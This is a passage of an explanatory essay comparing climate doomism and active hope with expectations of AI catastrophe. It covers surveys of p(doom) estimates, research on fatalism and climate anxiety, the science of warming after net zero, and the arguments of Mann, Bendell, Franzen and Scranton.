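# Climate doomism, active hope and what they teach people who expect an AI catastrophe

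## What doomism, hope and climate anxiety mean, and why AI risk is compared with climate change

A climate doomer thinks it is too late to act, whereas an AI doomer usually thinks that a catastrophe is likely and that people must act to prevent it. A finding about one group may therefore not hold for the other.

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent catastrophic warming or usefully reduce it, so action is pointless. *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024), by researchers at the University of British Columbia, defines it in much the same way. The paper adds that scholars use the term loosely, often as a synonym for eco-anxiety, climate grief or solastalgia (the distress people feel when the place they live in changes). An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss, caused by advanced AI. Climate scientists and activists have argued for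 years over whether hope moves people to act and how to keep working without expecting to win. They also disagree about whether telling people it is too late stops them from acting, as the climate scientist Michael Mann holds. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely now face the same questions.

### The two meanings of "doomer"

*What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page on AISafety.info, where volunteers and specialists explain AI risk to newcomers, lists several views that can earn a person the label. The mildest is that extinction from AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice. Many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI laboratories hold this view, and it underlies the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A stronger view is that extinction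 is highly probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think humanity will probably fail to prevent it but that trying is still worthwhile. The most extreme view is that extinction is inevitable and prevention is not worth attempting. Only this last view matches climate doomism, and according to AISafety.info few people hold it about AI.

Even careful writers confuse conditional warnings with fatalism. Dahlgren's blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?* presents Yudkowsky as the archetypal AI doomer, someone who seems to think that AI of human-level generality will inevitably kill everyone, and points to the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But that title is conditional, and Yudkowsky has proposed drastic ways to make sure nobody builds it. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries which break limits on computing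 power should lose their data centres to air strikes, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He would have no reason to propose this if he thought the catastrophe was inevitable.

Some people also use the label to attack their opponents. David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *some reasons to not say doomer*, objects to the word because people argue badly about anything that has become part of their identity, and "doomer" turns an estimate into an identity. The writer Rob Bensinger has suggested sorting people by their estimate of the risk instead. Those who put it below about 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists" (AGI is short for artificial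 general intelligence), those between 2% and 20% "AGI-wary", those between 20% and 80% "AGI-alarmed" and the rest "AGI-grim". He has separate names for views on whether and when anyone should build AGI, because a person's estimate does not determine which policy she supports, but none of his terms has caught on.

### Likelihood, difference made and motivation

Much of the trouble comes from treating three questions as one: how likely the bad outcome is, how much action would change it, and what keeps a person acting.

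Suppose a woman applies for a job that two hundred other people want. She thinks her chance of rejection is 95% if she applies and 100% if she doesn't, so an evening's work on the letter improves her chances by five percentage points, which may well be worth the time. We can't tell from these probabilities why she writes it. Perhaps she promised her sister, or she enjoys writing letters. Her brother is waiting for the result of an exam that he almost certainly passed. He lies awake even though failure is unlikely and he can no longer change the result.

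A person's credence in an outcome is only the probability she assigns to it. Optimism is the expectation that things will turn out well, though people use the word as much for a temperament as for a forecast. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* describes how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded when asked for her p(doom), the usual shorthand for a credence in AI catastrophe. She said she was an optimist, and when asked whether that meant zero, she said it was about 15%.

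Fatalism is the belief that nothing a person does will change the outcome, whether that outcome is good or bad. A fatalist can therefore be cheerful, and is sometimes right. Climate doomism combines fatalism with the expectation of disaster. The opposite of fatalism is efficacy, the belief that action works. Psychologists distinguish personal efficacy (what I do matters) from collective efficacy (what we do matters). A person can have either without the other. A voter, for example, may think her own ballot negligible and her party's campaign decisive.

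Questionnaires do not always separate these beliefs. The Vancouver researchers asked 1,542 speakers of American English how urgent the climate crisis was, how feasible it was to address, and how much their own actions could do. They counted a response as doomist if it combined high urgency with low feasibility, low agency, or both. Feasibility here is close to likelihood, since it reflects whether people believe that anyone will deal with the crisis, while agency concerns the difference their own actions can make. This rule groups a respondent who expects governments to fail but still thinks her own efforts count with one who has given up on everything.

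Hope is mostly a matter of motivation. To hope for something ordinarily means to want it and think it possible, so a job applicant who puts the chance of an offer at 5% can be hopeful without being optimistic. How hope affects behaviour depends on what it rests on. Action hope is directed at what oneself or others can do, while denial-based hope rests on thinking that the problem is not serious. A survey question that measures only whether people feel hopeful about the climate will count both kinds. There is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on climate engagement, which includes private behaviour, activism, policy support, donations and discussion meant to limit climate change.

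Some traditions try not to depend on expecting success. Active Hope, a practice that Joanna Macy and Chris Johnstone developed, means choosing a direction and acting towards it, with no need for optimism. Jem Bendell's Deep Adaptation means preparing for a collapse of society that he regards as inevitable or likely. Its adherents may have given up on preventing collapse and still be very active. In activist burnout, by contrast, people withdraw because they are exhausted and no longer believe in the work, sometimes without changing their view of the odds.

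*What is ‘climate anxiety’?* (Dunne, 2025) describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Its lead author, the psychologist Clara Kühner, uses "climate anxiety" broadly, for feelings of anxiety or worry about climate change. The American Psychological Association has defined "eco-anxiety" in nearly the same way, and most researchers measure either one by questionnaire, so "climate anxiety" covers both here. Kühner regards the feeling as a normal reaction to a real threat and advises professional help where it disturbs sleep or daily functioning, so a high score is not a diagnosis. The concept also fits some places less well than others. Charles Ogunbode, a psychologist at the University of Nottingham, calls the discussion western-centric and cites research with young people in three African countries whose main emotion resembled a helpless pessimism, which is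 closer to fatalism than to worry.

### Why AI risk is compared with climate change

Dahlgren finds that the climate and AI debates both centre on a point of no return: tipping points in the climate, and the moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves. In both, she sees a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than missing technology, and companies that put profit ahead of the public. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, made the point about companies in a speech in October 2026. He said oil companies had lied about climate change and part of the AI industry was now calling the risks of AI fake, according to a tabloid account, RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

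Human activity has warmed the planet by roughly 1.4 °C since the late nineteenth century. The year 2024 was the first to average more than 1.5 °C of warming, the limit that governments agreed to pursue in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The limit applies to an average over decades, so a single hot year does not breach it. The damage grows with each increment of warming. The Vancouver researchers, following Mann, compare this to walking further into a minefield, where every step adds danger. They criticise images of a cliff edge or a threshold because these suggest that one side is safe and the other is lost.

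The comparison with AI is weaker here. If the world passes 1.5 °C, holding warming to 1.7 °C instead of 1.8 °C still spares people harm, but there are no lesser degrees of extinction, so the case for continued effort is different. There may also be less time with AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has said that climate change gave the world decades to respond and that AI may not, according to the International Business Times.

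### How far estimates of AI catastrophe spread

The broadest evidence comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers gave an average probability of 18.3% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Bensinger's "AGI-alarmed" band begins at 20%, which is high but not rare among these researchers. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the leading companies.

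Forecasters tend to give lower estimates, partly because they are asked different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points, according to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

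Individual estimates of the chance of doom from AI listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though the people listed do not all mean the same thing by doom. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss in a series of filmed interviews, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The makers of the series acknowledge that they drew disproportionately on safety teams.

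Some of the spread in estimates comes from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, though people who were already worried may be the ones who read up. Others doubt that the numbers mean much. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, calls 10% within a decade not unreasonable but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it.

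Many of the highest figures are conditional, and this matters more for the question of despair than their size does. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Such a figure is an argument for regulation. Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 50%. A fatalist may also say 50%, because he thinks the odds are even whatever anyone does. Both report the same p(doom), but she believes a slowdown would cut the risk by 50 percentage points.

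### How to read r, d and a prediction interval

Studies of doomism, hope and anxiety report the size of an effect in one of two ways. One is the correlation, r, which measures how closely two things vary together across people, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 to 1. If hope and climate engagement correlate at r = 0.3 and both follow a bell curve, about 60% of people with above-average hope also show above-average engagement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At r = 0.1, the share is 53%.

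The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average). If people who read a hopeful message score d = 0.2 above people who read nothing, the average reader outscores about 58% of the non-readers. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large; for r, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

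Kühner's team pooled only correlational studies, which can't show what causes what. People who regularly encounter climate information, such as climate scientists and journalists, were among those who reported more climate anxiety. If anxious people are also more active, anxiety may have moved them to act, or activism may have exposed them to more bad news. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcomes, so the interventions can be compared directly.

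Meta-analyses usually give an average effect with a confidence interval, which shows how precisely researchers have estimated that average. A prediction interval is wider and often more useful because it gives the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable study would probably fall. For example, a hypothetical average correlation of 0.2 between hope and action might have a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.25 and a prediction interval from −0.1 to 0.5. The average would be clearly above zero, but in some countries or groups hopeful people might act no more than others, or less.

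## The case that doomism weakens climate action

Michael Mann, the climate scientist behind the "hockey stick" graph of the past thousand years' temperatures, has argued against climate doomism for almost a decade. Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* reports a 2024 talk in which he summarised his case. He said that the science does not justify doomism and that the belief may lead people into inaction. He added that "bad actors" encourage it because it sidelines the people most likely to campaign, which suits polluters and petrostates (countries that depend on oil and gas income). His claim about the science has far better support than his claims about how doomism affects people and who encourages it.

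### The dispute over "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017 New York Magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", an essay by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about what unchecked warming could cause, including famine, economic collapse and plagues from thawing ice. Within about a day people had shared it more than 132,000 times on Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017). Mann objected on Facebook to its "doomist framing", and days later Mann, Hassol and Toles (2017) repeated the objection in The Washington Post. They wrote that doomist rhetoric is in many ways "as pernicious as outright climate change denial", because nobody has a reason to cut emissions if warming is either a hoax or beyond human control.

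Mann and colleagues also listed errors by Wallace-Wells. He had opened with the flooding of a seed vault in Norway, but one of the vault's creators said it had not really flooded. He had exaggerated the near-term threat from frozen methane. He had also reported that the globe was warming more than twice as fast as scientists had thought, when researchers had only corrected one satellite record that had shown less warming than the others.

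In Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017), most of the scientists agreed that the essay went beyond the evidence. Daniel Swain of the University of California wrote that no plausible scenario makes the Earth truly uninhabitable. David Archer of the University of Chicago also found inaccuracies but thought the essay's overall thrust was not wrong. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn criticised the inaccuracies too, but he approved of the attention to unlikely outcomes because such outcomes make up a large part of the total risk.

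It is less clear that the essay was doomist. Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, which defends the essay, describes it as a thought experiment about what could happen if humanity fails to cut emissions drastically. That is a conditional warning, like the title of Yudkowsky's book. A writer can exaggerate the danger of doing nothing without implying that action is useless. Mann and colleagues accused Wallace-Wells of presenting the problem as unsolvable, but the errors they listed mostly concern how bad warming could get and how soon.

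Mann went further in *The New Climate War* (2021), writing that doomism "arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial" (quoted in *Navigating the climate change minefield*). In 2025 he and the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez published *Science Under Siege*. In an extract, *Action on climate change faces new threat*, they criticise what they call "soft doomism", the view that cutting emissions will not be enough to prevent catastrophic warming, and apply the label to two well-known climate scientists, Kevin Anderson and James Hansen.

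Hansen, at least, does not fit the definition of a climate doomist, because he has not concluded that action is pointless. He thinks the world will miss its targets, but he wants to consider geoengineering, such as putting reflective chemicals into the stratosphere. Mann and Hotez have good reasons to worry about geoengineering, since its side effects are unpredictable and the promise of a technical fix can become an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

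### Why warming should roughly stop at net zero

Many people believe that past emissions have already made a good deal more warming unavoidable, and this belief comes from legitimate research. Until the mid-2000s, many climate models did not include the carbon cycle, so researchers could not use them to find out what would happen if emissions stopped. Instead, they usually modelled what would happen if the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air stayed constant, and found that the world would warm by roughly another 0.4–0.5 °C over the next few centuries (Hausfather, 2021, *Will global warming ‘stop’ as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*).

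Keeping the CO2 concentration constant, however, would require people to go on emitting around 30% of the current amount, and less as time passed, because land and oceans absorb about half of what they emit each year. If people stopped emitting CO2, or removed as much as they emitted (net zero), the concentration would fall.

Two processes then push the surface temperature in opposite directions:

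- The oceans have taken up more than 90% of the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and they have not finished warming. As they warm they draw less heat from the air, so the surface gets warmer.
- Land and oceans go on absorbing CO2 from past emissions, quickly at first and then more slowly. The air holds less CO2 and traps less heat, so the surface gets cooler.

The two effects happen to be about the same size, and they fade at a similar pace, so the temperature stays roughly level for centuries.

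To test this, modellers ran 18 Earth system models, which do include the carbon cycle, and stopped emissions after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, enough for about 2 °C of warming. Fifty years later, the results ranged from 0.3 °C of cooling to 0.3 °C of further warming and averaged 0.03 °C of cooling. In a preprint, *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in ten models. On average, after 50 years the oceans had added about 0.2 °C and the carbon sinks had removed about the same amount. The ocean effect varied between models more than twice as much as the sink effect.

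So "warming stops" is a best estimate that could be wrong in either direction, and it is less reliable in a hotter world. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from several models. It found little further change if emissions stopped at 2 °C of warming or less, but at higher levels most models simulated continued warming. One possible reason, according to Hausfather, is that stopping emissions later may thaw more permafrost, which releases carbon. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization*, in Frontiers in Science, warns that significant warming after net zero remains possible and that climate policy overlooks the risk.

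Future warming also depends on emissions other than CO2. Aerosols, tiny particles of sulphur or nitrogen, reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming. They fall out of the air quickly, so ending CO2 and aerosol emissions together would leave the world about 0.4 °C warmer than ending CO2 emissions alone. Ending methane emissions would have a cooling effect, because most methane disappears within about 12 years and its warming fades with it. Hausfather's best estimate is that the world would cool by about 0.2 °C by 2100, give or take 0.5 °C, if all human emissions that affect the climate stopped. According to the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026), Nathaniel Tarshish of Harvard and his co-authors projected in July 2026 that net zero for all greenhouse gases, if the world reached it this century and kept to it, would lower the temperature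 by at least 0.6 °C over the following centuries.

How much more the world warms therefore depends mostly on what people emit from now on, and even small differences in emissions matter. In the simulations in *Detectability of Post‐Net Zero Climate Changes and the Effects of Delay* (King, 2025), another five years of high emissions had a detectable effect on global temperature and sea ice, and significantly changed local temperatures for most of the world's population. This is strong evidence against the doomist claim that nothing people do will make a difference.

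It does not refute someone who thinks that governments will never reach net zero, because that is a political forecast and climate models take emissions as an input. Mann and Hotez make this distinction when they accuse Hansen of mixing gloomy assumptions about policy with claims about physics. Mann's optimism about the 1.5 °C limit needs the same care. In 2024 he said it was not too late to stay below the limit, since the obstacles were "entirely political". A study from April 2026 described that outcome as "increasingly unlikely" unless temperatures first overshoot the limit, according to Carbon Pulse's *Net zero pledges narrow gap to 2C pathway* (2026). Limiting warming to 1.5 °C in the long run would require net zero CO2 emissions by 2045 and net zero greenhouse gas emissions around 2060, according to an analysis in Carbon Pulse's *Net zero CO2 emissions by 2045, fossil fuel phaseout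 by 2070* (2026). It is now reasonable to think it is too late to avoid crossing 1.5 °C, but it does not follow that it is too late to limit warming.

### Rising seas

Doomists are right about some losses. Glaciers, ice sheets and the deep ocean respond slowly to warming, so the sea will keep rising for centuries after the air stops warming. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, has very high confidence that deep ocean warming is irreversible for centuries to millennia.

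In *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) estimated how much sea levels will rise by 2300 because of past emissions. They simulated cutting all greenhouse gas emissions to zero in a given year. Emissions up to 2020 alone commit the world to a rise of about 0.29 metres above the 1995–2014 average (likely range 0.20 to 0.41). If emissions followed a path close to current policies until 2090 and then stopped, the rise would be 1.08 metres. On the most stringent path they tested, it would be 0.44 metres, so more than half of the 1.08 metres depends on decisions people have yet to make.

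Ice-sheet specialists are gloomier. Stokes, Bamber and colleagues report in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025) that ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica has quadrupled since the 1990s. They suspect that the safe limit for the ice sheets is close to 1 °C of warming, or lower, a level the world has already passed. If warming stayed at 1.2 °C, the sea would probably rise by several metres over the coming centuries, according to ICCI's summary of their paper, *Returning Closer to 1°C or Below is Essential for Polar Ice Sheets* (2025). Around 230 million people live within a metre of sea level.

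The two estimates differ partly because of their assumptions. Nauels and colleagues stop counting in 2300 and let temperatures respond to the end of emissions, whereas the figure of several metres assumes that today's warming persists. Nauels and colleagues also warn that scientists poorly understand how ice sheets behave. Under either estimate, some coastal places will probably be lost, but emissions still affect how many, and how long their residents have to prepare.

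### McPherson's extinction date

The ecologist Guy McPherson has made a much stronger claim. Mann and colleagues wrote in 2017 that he insisted exponential climate change would probably wipe out humans and all other species within ten years, more than nine of which have now passed.

A forecast can be wrong about the date by a few decades and still be right about the mechanism. In predictions of near-term extinction, that mechanism is often a huge release of methane from thawing permafrost or the seabed. Some doomers believe that enough methane has already escaped to make extinction-level warming unavoidable, according to the Harvard Gazette.

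In his review for Science Feedback, Christopher Colose of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies wrote that studies of how frozen methane behaves do not support an abrupt release, and that observations show no sign of one. High-latitude summers were hotter than today's in the mid-Holocene, around 6,000 years ago, and in the Eemian, a warm period about 125,000 years ago, yet neither period had an abrupt release. A slow leak is plausible, but methane soon turns into CO2, and the air already holds some 200 times as much CO2 as methane. The warming is also not exponential in the way McPherson's argument requires. Colose described it as rising smoothly, roughly in line with the total carbon that people have emitted.

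Richard Betts, of the UK's Met Office, added that a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus is not a plausible threat to the Earth. Even so, Colose thought 4–5 °C of warming by 2100 was possible if people did nothing about emissions, and that beyond this level parts of the tropics could become too hot for the human body.

### From belief to inaction

Mann's second step, that there is no reason to try if nothing can reduce the harm, describes what a consistent doomist ought to do. But people are not always consistent, and they may have reasons to act that do not depend on preventing catastrophe.

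In *Climate deniers and climate doomers are more alike*, a post in her newsletter Sustainability by Numbers, data scientist Hannah Ritchie argues that deniers tell people there is no problem, doomers tell them the problem is hopeless, and both messages lead to inaction. In her experience denial is shrinking while doomism grows, so she thinks campaigners should put at least as much effort into countering doomism as denial. She admits that this rests on a sample of one. A reader asked for data and objected that many so-called doomers expect a grim future but still work to reduce harm, sometimes by trying to cut emissions.

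Academics have made similar arguments. *I have no future* (2025), a peer-reviewed comment in the journal *Environmental Sociology*, calls doomism dangerous because it produces a despair that undermines action and harms mental health. It proposes four messages in reply:

1. Doomism misunderstands the science.
2. Reducing the extent of warming can still save a great deal.
3. People widely underestimate how much support there is for climate action.
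4. Climate change could prompt a move to a fairer society that improves wellbeing.

The first two follow from the physics. The third is the most interesting because it addresses political pessimists, whose pessimism doesn't depend on the physics. If someone expects governments to fail because she thinks nobody else cares, accurate polling could change her mind.

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb et al., 2020) classifies arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. Some shift responsibility to other people or countries, some promote solutions that change little, and some dwell on the downsides of climate policy. Doomism belongs to the fourth group, "surrender", which includes the claims that real change is impossible and that it is already too late. The scheme is useful for recognising these arguments, but because it sorts them by what they would justify, it cannot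 show how many people believe them or what those people then do.

Citing research, Mann and colleagues wrote in 2017 that worry, interest and hope motivate people most and that fear tends to make them disengage. An article in Common Dreams (2017) questioned this. It suggested that scientists had reacted with such hostility to Wallace-Wells because of the notion of "paralysis" and their habit of sticking to the most defensible positions. His essay frightened people, but someone can be frightened without believing it is too late, so evidence about fear does not show what effect doomism has. The Vancouver researchers cite a survey in which more people opposed climate action out of doomist beliefs than out of scepticism, but they also say that more work is needed to link countering doomism to changes in behaviour.

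### Who spreads doomism

The political step contains two easily confused claims, that fossil-fuel interests gain from doomism and that they promote it.

If doomism does reduce action, it plausibly benefits companies that sell oil and gas, because would-be campaigners stay at home. Mann and Hotez think these companies also benefit when doomers' attacks on climate scientists split the movement. They quote self-described doomers who call Mann and his fellow climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe dealers in "hopium", a blend of hope and opium.

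They offer much less evidence for the second claim, that polluters, petrostates and plutocrats are "fanning" doomism and that bots and trolls have carefully nurtured the quarrel. Their evidence in *Action on climate change faces new threat* consists of tweets, including some by Eliot Jacobson, who has about 75,000 followers and calls himself a doomer. They cite no company document, payment or analysis of accounts. The tweets show that some people are hostile to Mann, but not that anyone paid for the hostility or organised it.

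Internal memos, money traced from a company to a doomist author, or a network of fake accounts linked to a government or an industry would support the claim. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, made a case of this kind about denial, arguing that industry-funded campaigns had exaggerated the uncertainty in climate science. But funders can hide. Lord Lawson, founder of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that campaigns against climate policy, refused to disclose who paid for it, according to RealClimate (2020). The lack of documents therefore does not prove that industry has no part in doomism, but until someone produces them the claim is only an assertion.

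Mann and Hotez also give a simpler explanation for the spread of doomism, which is that extreme claims go viral and the people who make them can earn money from the following they attract. Wallace-Wells's essay became the most-read article in New York Magazine's history, according to Sierra Club. Readers' interest in disaster could account for much of the spread of doomism, even without oil companies promoting it.

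Asking who benefits can also mislead, as the response to a memo by Bill Gates showed. In October 2025, shortly before the United Nations climate conference in Brazil, Gates published *Three tough truths about climate*. He wrote that climate change is serious and will hurt the poorest most, but will not end humanity. He argued that a doomsday outlook had led climate campaigners to focus too much on near-term emissions targets and too little on health and poverty. Mann and other climate scientists replied that this was a false choice, because warming does the most damage in poor countries and cutting emissions helps protect them. Donald Trump, who calls climate change a hoax, welcomed the memo as an admission that Gates had been wrong. The memo's attack on doomism pleased an opponent of climate action, but that is no reason to think Trump was behind it.

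### The 1.5 °C target as a cliff edge

The first reply to Mann is that climate campaigners and diplomats helped to create the belief he opposes. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that the temperature targets were chosen politically and don't mark physical thresholds. The economist William Nordhaus first proposed 2 °C in a thought experiment in the 1970s, and diplomats added the stricter 1.5 °C target in Paris.

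News reports often presented a political deadline as a physical one. In 2018 The Guardian announced in a headline that the world had 12 years to limit climate catastrophe. The IPCC report it was covering gave 2030 as the approximate deadline for holding warming to 1.5 °C. Once the date or the limit had passed, anyone who took the headline literally would conclude that catastrophe was inevitable.

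Mann can accept much of this, since he prefers to compare warming to a minefield rather than a cliff. Yet he and Hotez write that the world can still avert "a catastrophic planetary warming of 1.5 degrees", which implies that catastrophe begins at that number. Readers who believe them will have a reason to despair if the world passes 1.5 °C.

The essay in Asterisk grants that the targets also gave governments and campaigners a common goal, and that the activism around 1.5 °C arguably worked. The Sunrise Movement, a group of young American activists, adopted the number, as did President Joe Biden, whose administration later spent heavily on solar power, wind power and electric vehicles. Governments and campaigners might have achieved less without a numerical target.

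The Vancouver researchers tested whether the image of a cliff makes people more doomist. They assigned Americans who accept that climate change is real to read a short article that called it a cliff edge, a minefield or an issue. They asked the roughly 1,200 who had read attentively how likely the United States was to avoid the worst. The estimated chance of a pessimistic answer was 66% for the issue wording, 59% for the cliff and 58% for the minefield. Only the minefield result differed significantly from the result for the issue wording, and the cliff and minefield results did not differ significantly from each other. Neither image reduced pessimism much unless the article also described people doing something about the problem.

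So the cliff image did not make readers more fatalistic, although critics of such images would have expected it to. But these readers were told that the edge still lay ahead and that there was time to act. The experiment did not test how people respond when they hear that the world has already gone over the edge.

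## The case that hope of prevention should be given up

Michael Mann treats the writers who say it is too late as one camp, criticising Jem Bendell, Jonathan Franzen, Roy Scranton and Guy McPherson together in a chapter of *The New Climate War*. According to a hostile review, Another End of the World's *I Read Michael Mann's The New Climate War So You Don't Have To* (2021), he also calls Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience movement that began in Britain in 2018, "soft doomism".

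These people all distrust promises of rescue, but they make different claims. Some say that the collapse of society is certain, some that it is likely, and some that false hope does harm whatever the odds. Showing that collapse is certain would require ruling out every way of avoiding it, while showing that it is likely requires only a reasonable judgement about physics and politics together. The claim about false hope concerns psychology and how a movement spends its time and money, so a person could accept it and still think the odds of avoiding collapse were good.

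### Deep Adaptation

Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, had worked with charities, companies and governments for more than twenty years. He read recent climate science during unpaid leave and sent a paper to a management journal. The reviewers wanted major changes, and one asked him not to dishearten readers with talk of "inevitable near-term societal collapse". He refused, and his institute published the paper in July 2018. Readers downloaded it more than half a million times in the next year.

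Bendell (2018), in *Deep Adaptation*, calls collapse inevitable, catastrophe probable and human extinction possible. By collapse he means an uneven end to people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. He tells his readers that this will happen in their own lives: the power will fail, the taps will run dry and they will depend on neighbours for food. He proposes four questions to guide what people do next, the last of which he added after 2018:

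- Resilience: how do we keep what we really want to keep?
- Relinquishment: what must we let go of so as not to make matters worse? His examples include withdrawing from coastlines and closing vulnerable industrial plants.
- Restoration: what can we bring back to help us? He suggests seasonal diets, rewilded land and forms of play that need no electricity.
- Reconciliation: with what and whom can we make peace as we face our mortality?

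Much of the paper is about why environmentalists avoid the subject. People often told Bendell that it can't be too late, because if it were, they wouldn't have the energy to keep striving. He correctly replies that what people need to believe isn't evidence about the climate. He also argues that people can pass through despair, as some do after a bereavement or a terminal diagnosis, and find hope again in another form. He borrows the philosopher Jonathan Lear's phrase "radical hope" for the hope of a good future that nobody can yet picture.

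His evidence is that his mature students did not become apathetic or depressed when he asked them to consider collapse inevitable. They worried less about conforming and became more creative. But this is a teacher's account of his own students, whom he had first brought together in a supportive group, and it is weak evidence of how someone who reads the paper alone would react.

Bendell expects collapse, but he writes that cutting emissions and removing carbon from the air are "more critical than ever", because nobody can identify a point of no return until after it has passed. He does not think action is pointless, so he is not a climate doomist in the strict sense.

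### Franzen, Scranton and Extinction Rebellion

In *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, an essay for The New Yorker, the novelist Jonathan Franzen (2019) makes the fullest case against false hope. He says that he ran thousands of scenarios through his head and that the world met the 2 °C target in none of them. He argues that meeting it would require every major polluting country to shut down much of its energy and transport infrastructure. Governments would have to spend vast sums without waste, which the European Union failed to do when its biofuel mandate sped up the clearing of Indonesian forest for palm oil. Overwhelming numbers of people would have to accept high taxes and a reduced way of life without revolting.

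He thinks the hope of averting catastrophe does harm in three ways:

1. It makes people complacent, because someone who votes green and cycles to work may feel she has done all she can for the only cause that counts.
2. It uses up money. A billion dollars spent on high-speed trains is a billion that can't go to disaster preparation or humanitarian relief.
3. It may give way to despair when the hopeful scenario becomes impossible even in theory.

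He recommends a "balanced portfolio of hopes", most of them short-term and local, and gives the example of a farm in Santa Cruz that employs homeless people. He also counts fair elections and a free press as climate action, since a hotter world will need strong institutions.

Franzen still wants emissions to fall. He writes that half measures would delay the worst, and that cutting emissions would be right "even if it had no effect at all". The second reason is moral and does not depend on any forecast.

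His science is weaker. He treats 2 °C as a point of no return and says that in the long run it probably makes no difference how far the world overshoots it. But even above 2 °C, how hot the world gets depends mostly on how much people emit. He also takes a scientist's prediction of 2 °C to mean at least 2 °C, but a best estimate normally sits within a range, and the actual figure may be higher or lower.

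The argument about money is better, but it lacks a comparison. If half measures reduce harm, as Franzen says, then a billion dollars spent on cutting emissions also reduces harm, and it benefits people everywhere. He would have to show that the same money would do more good if spent on flood defences or relief funds.

Climate scientists and journalists disputed Franzen's essay on social media almost at once, according to KQED's *Jonathan Franzen Says It's Too Late for Us on Climate Change*. Eric Levitz of New York Magazine wrote that Franzen's pessimism was justified but his fatalism was not. Koomey recommends Levitz's article in *A wonderful summary of the climate problem*. The distinction is useful, although Franzen is a fatalist only about the 2 °C limit and the distant future. When New Humanist later asked whether critics had misunderstood him, Franzen said he "was well understood", at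 least by the hundreds of individuals who had responded to him.

Roy Scranton, an American writer who served as a soldier in Iraq, argues in *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene* (2015) that our present civilisation is already finished and that people will adapt only once they accept this. He compares this to his time in Baghdad, where he imagined his own death every morning and then told himself that he was already dead, so he could stop worrying and concentrate on bringing everyone back alive. Scranton gave up hope for himself but kept a goal that he could still reach, so the analogy offers less to someone who thinks the goal itself is lost.

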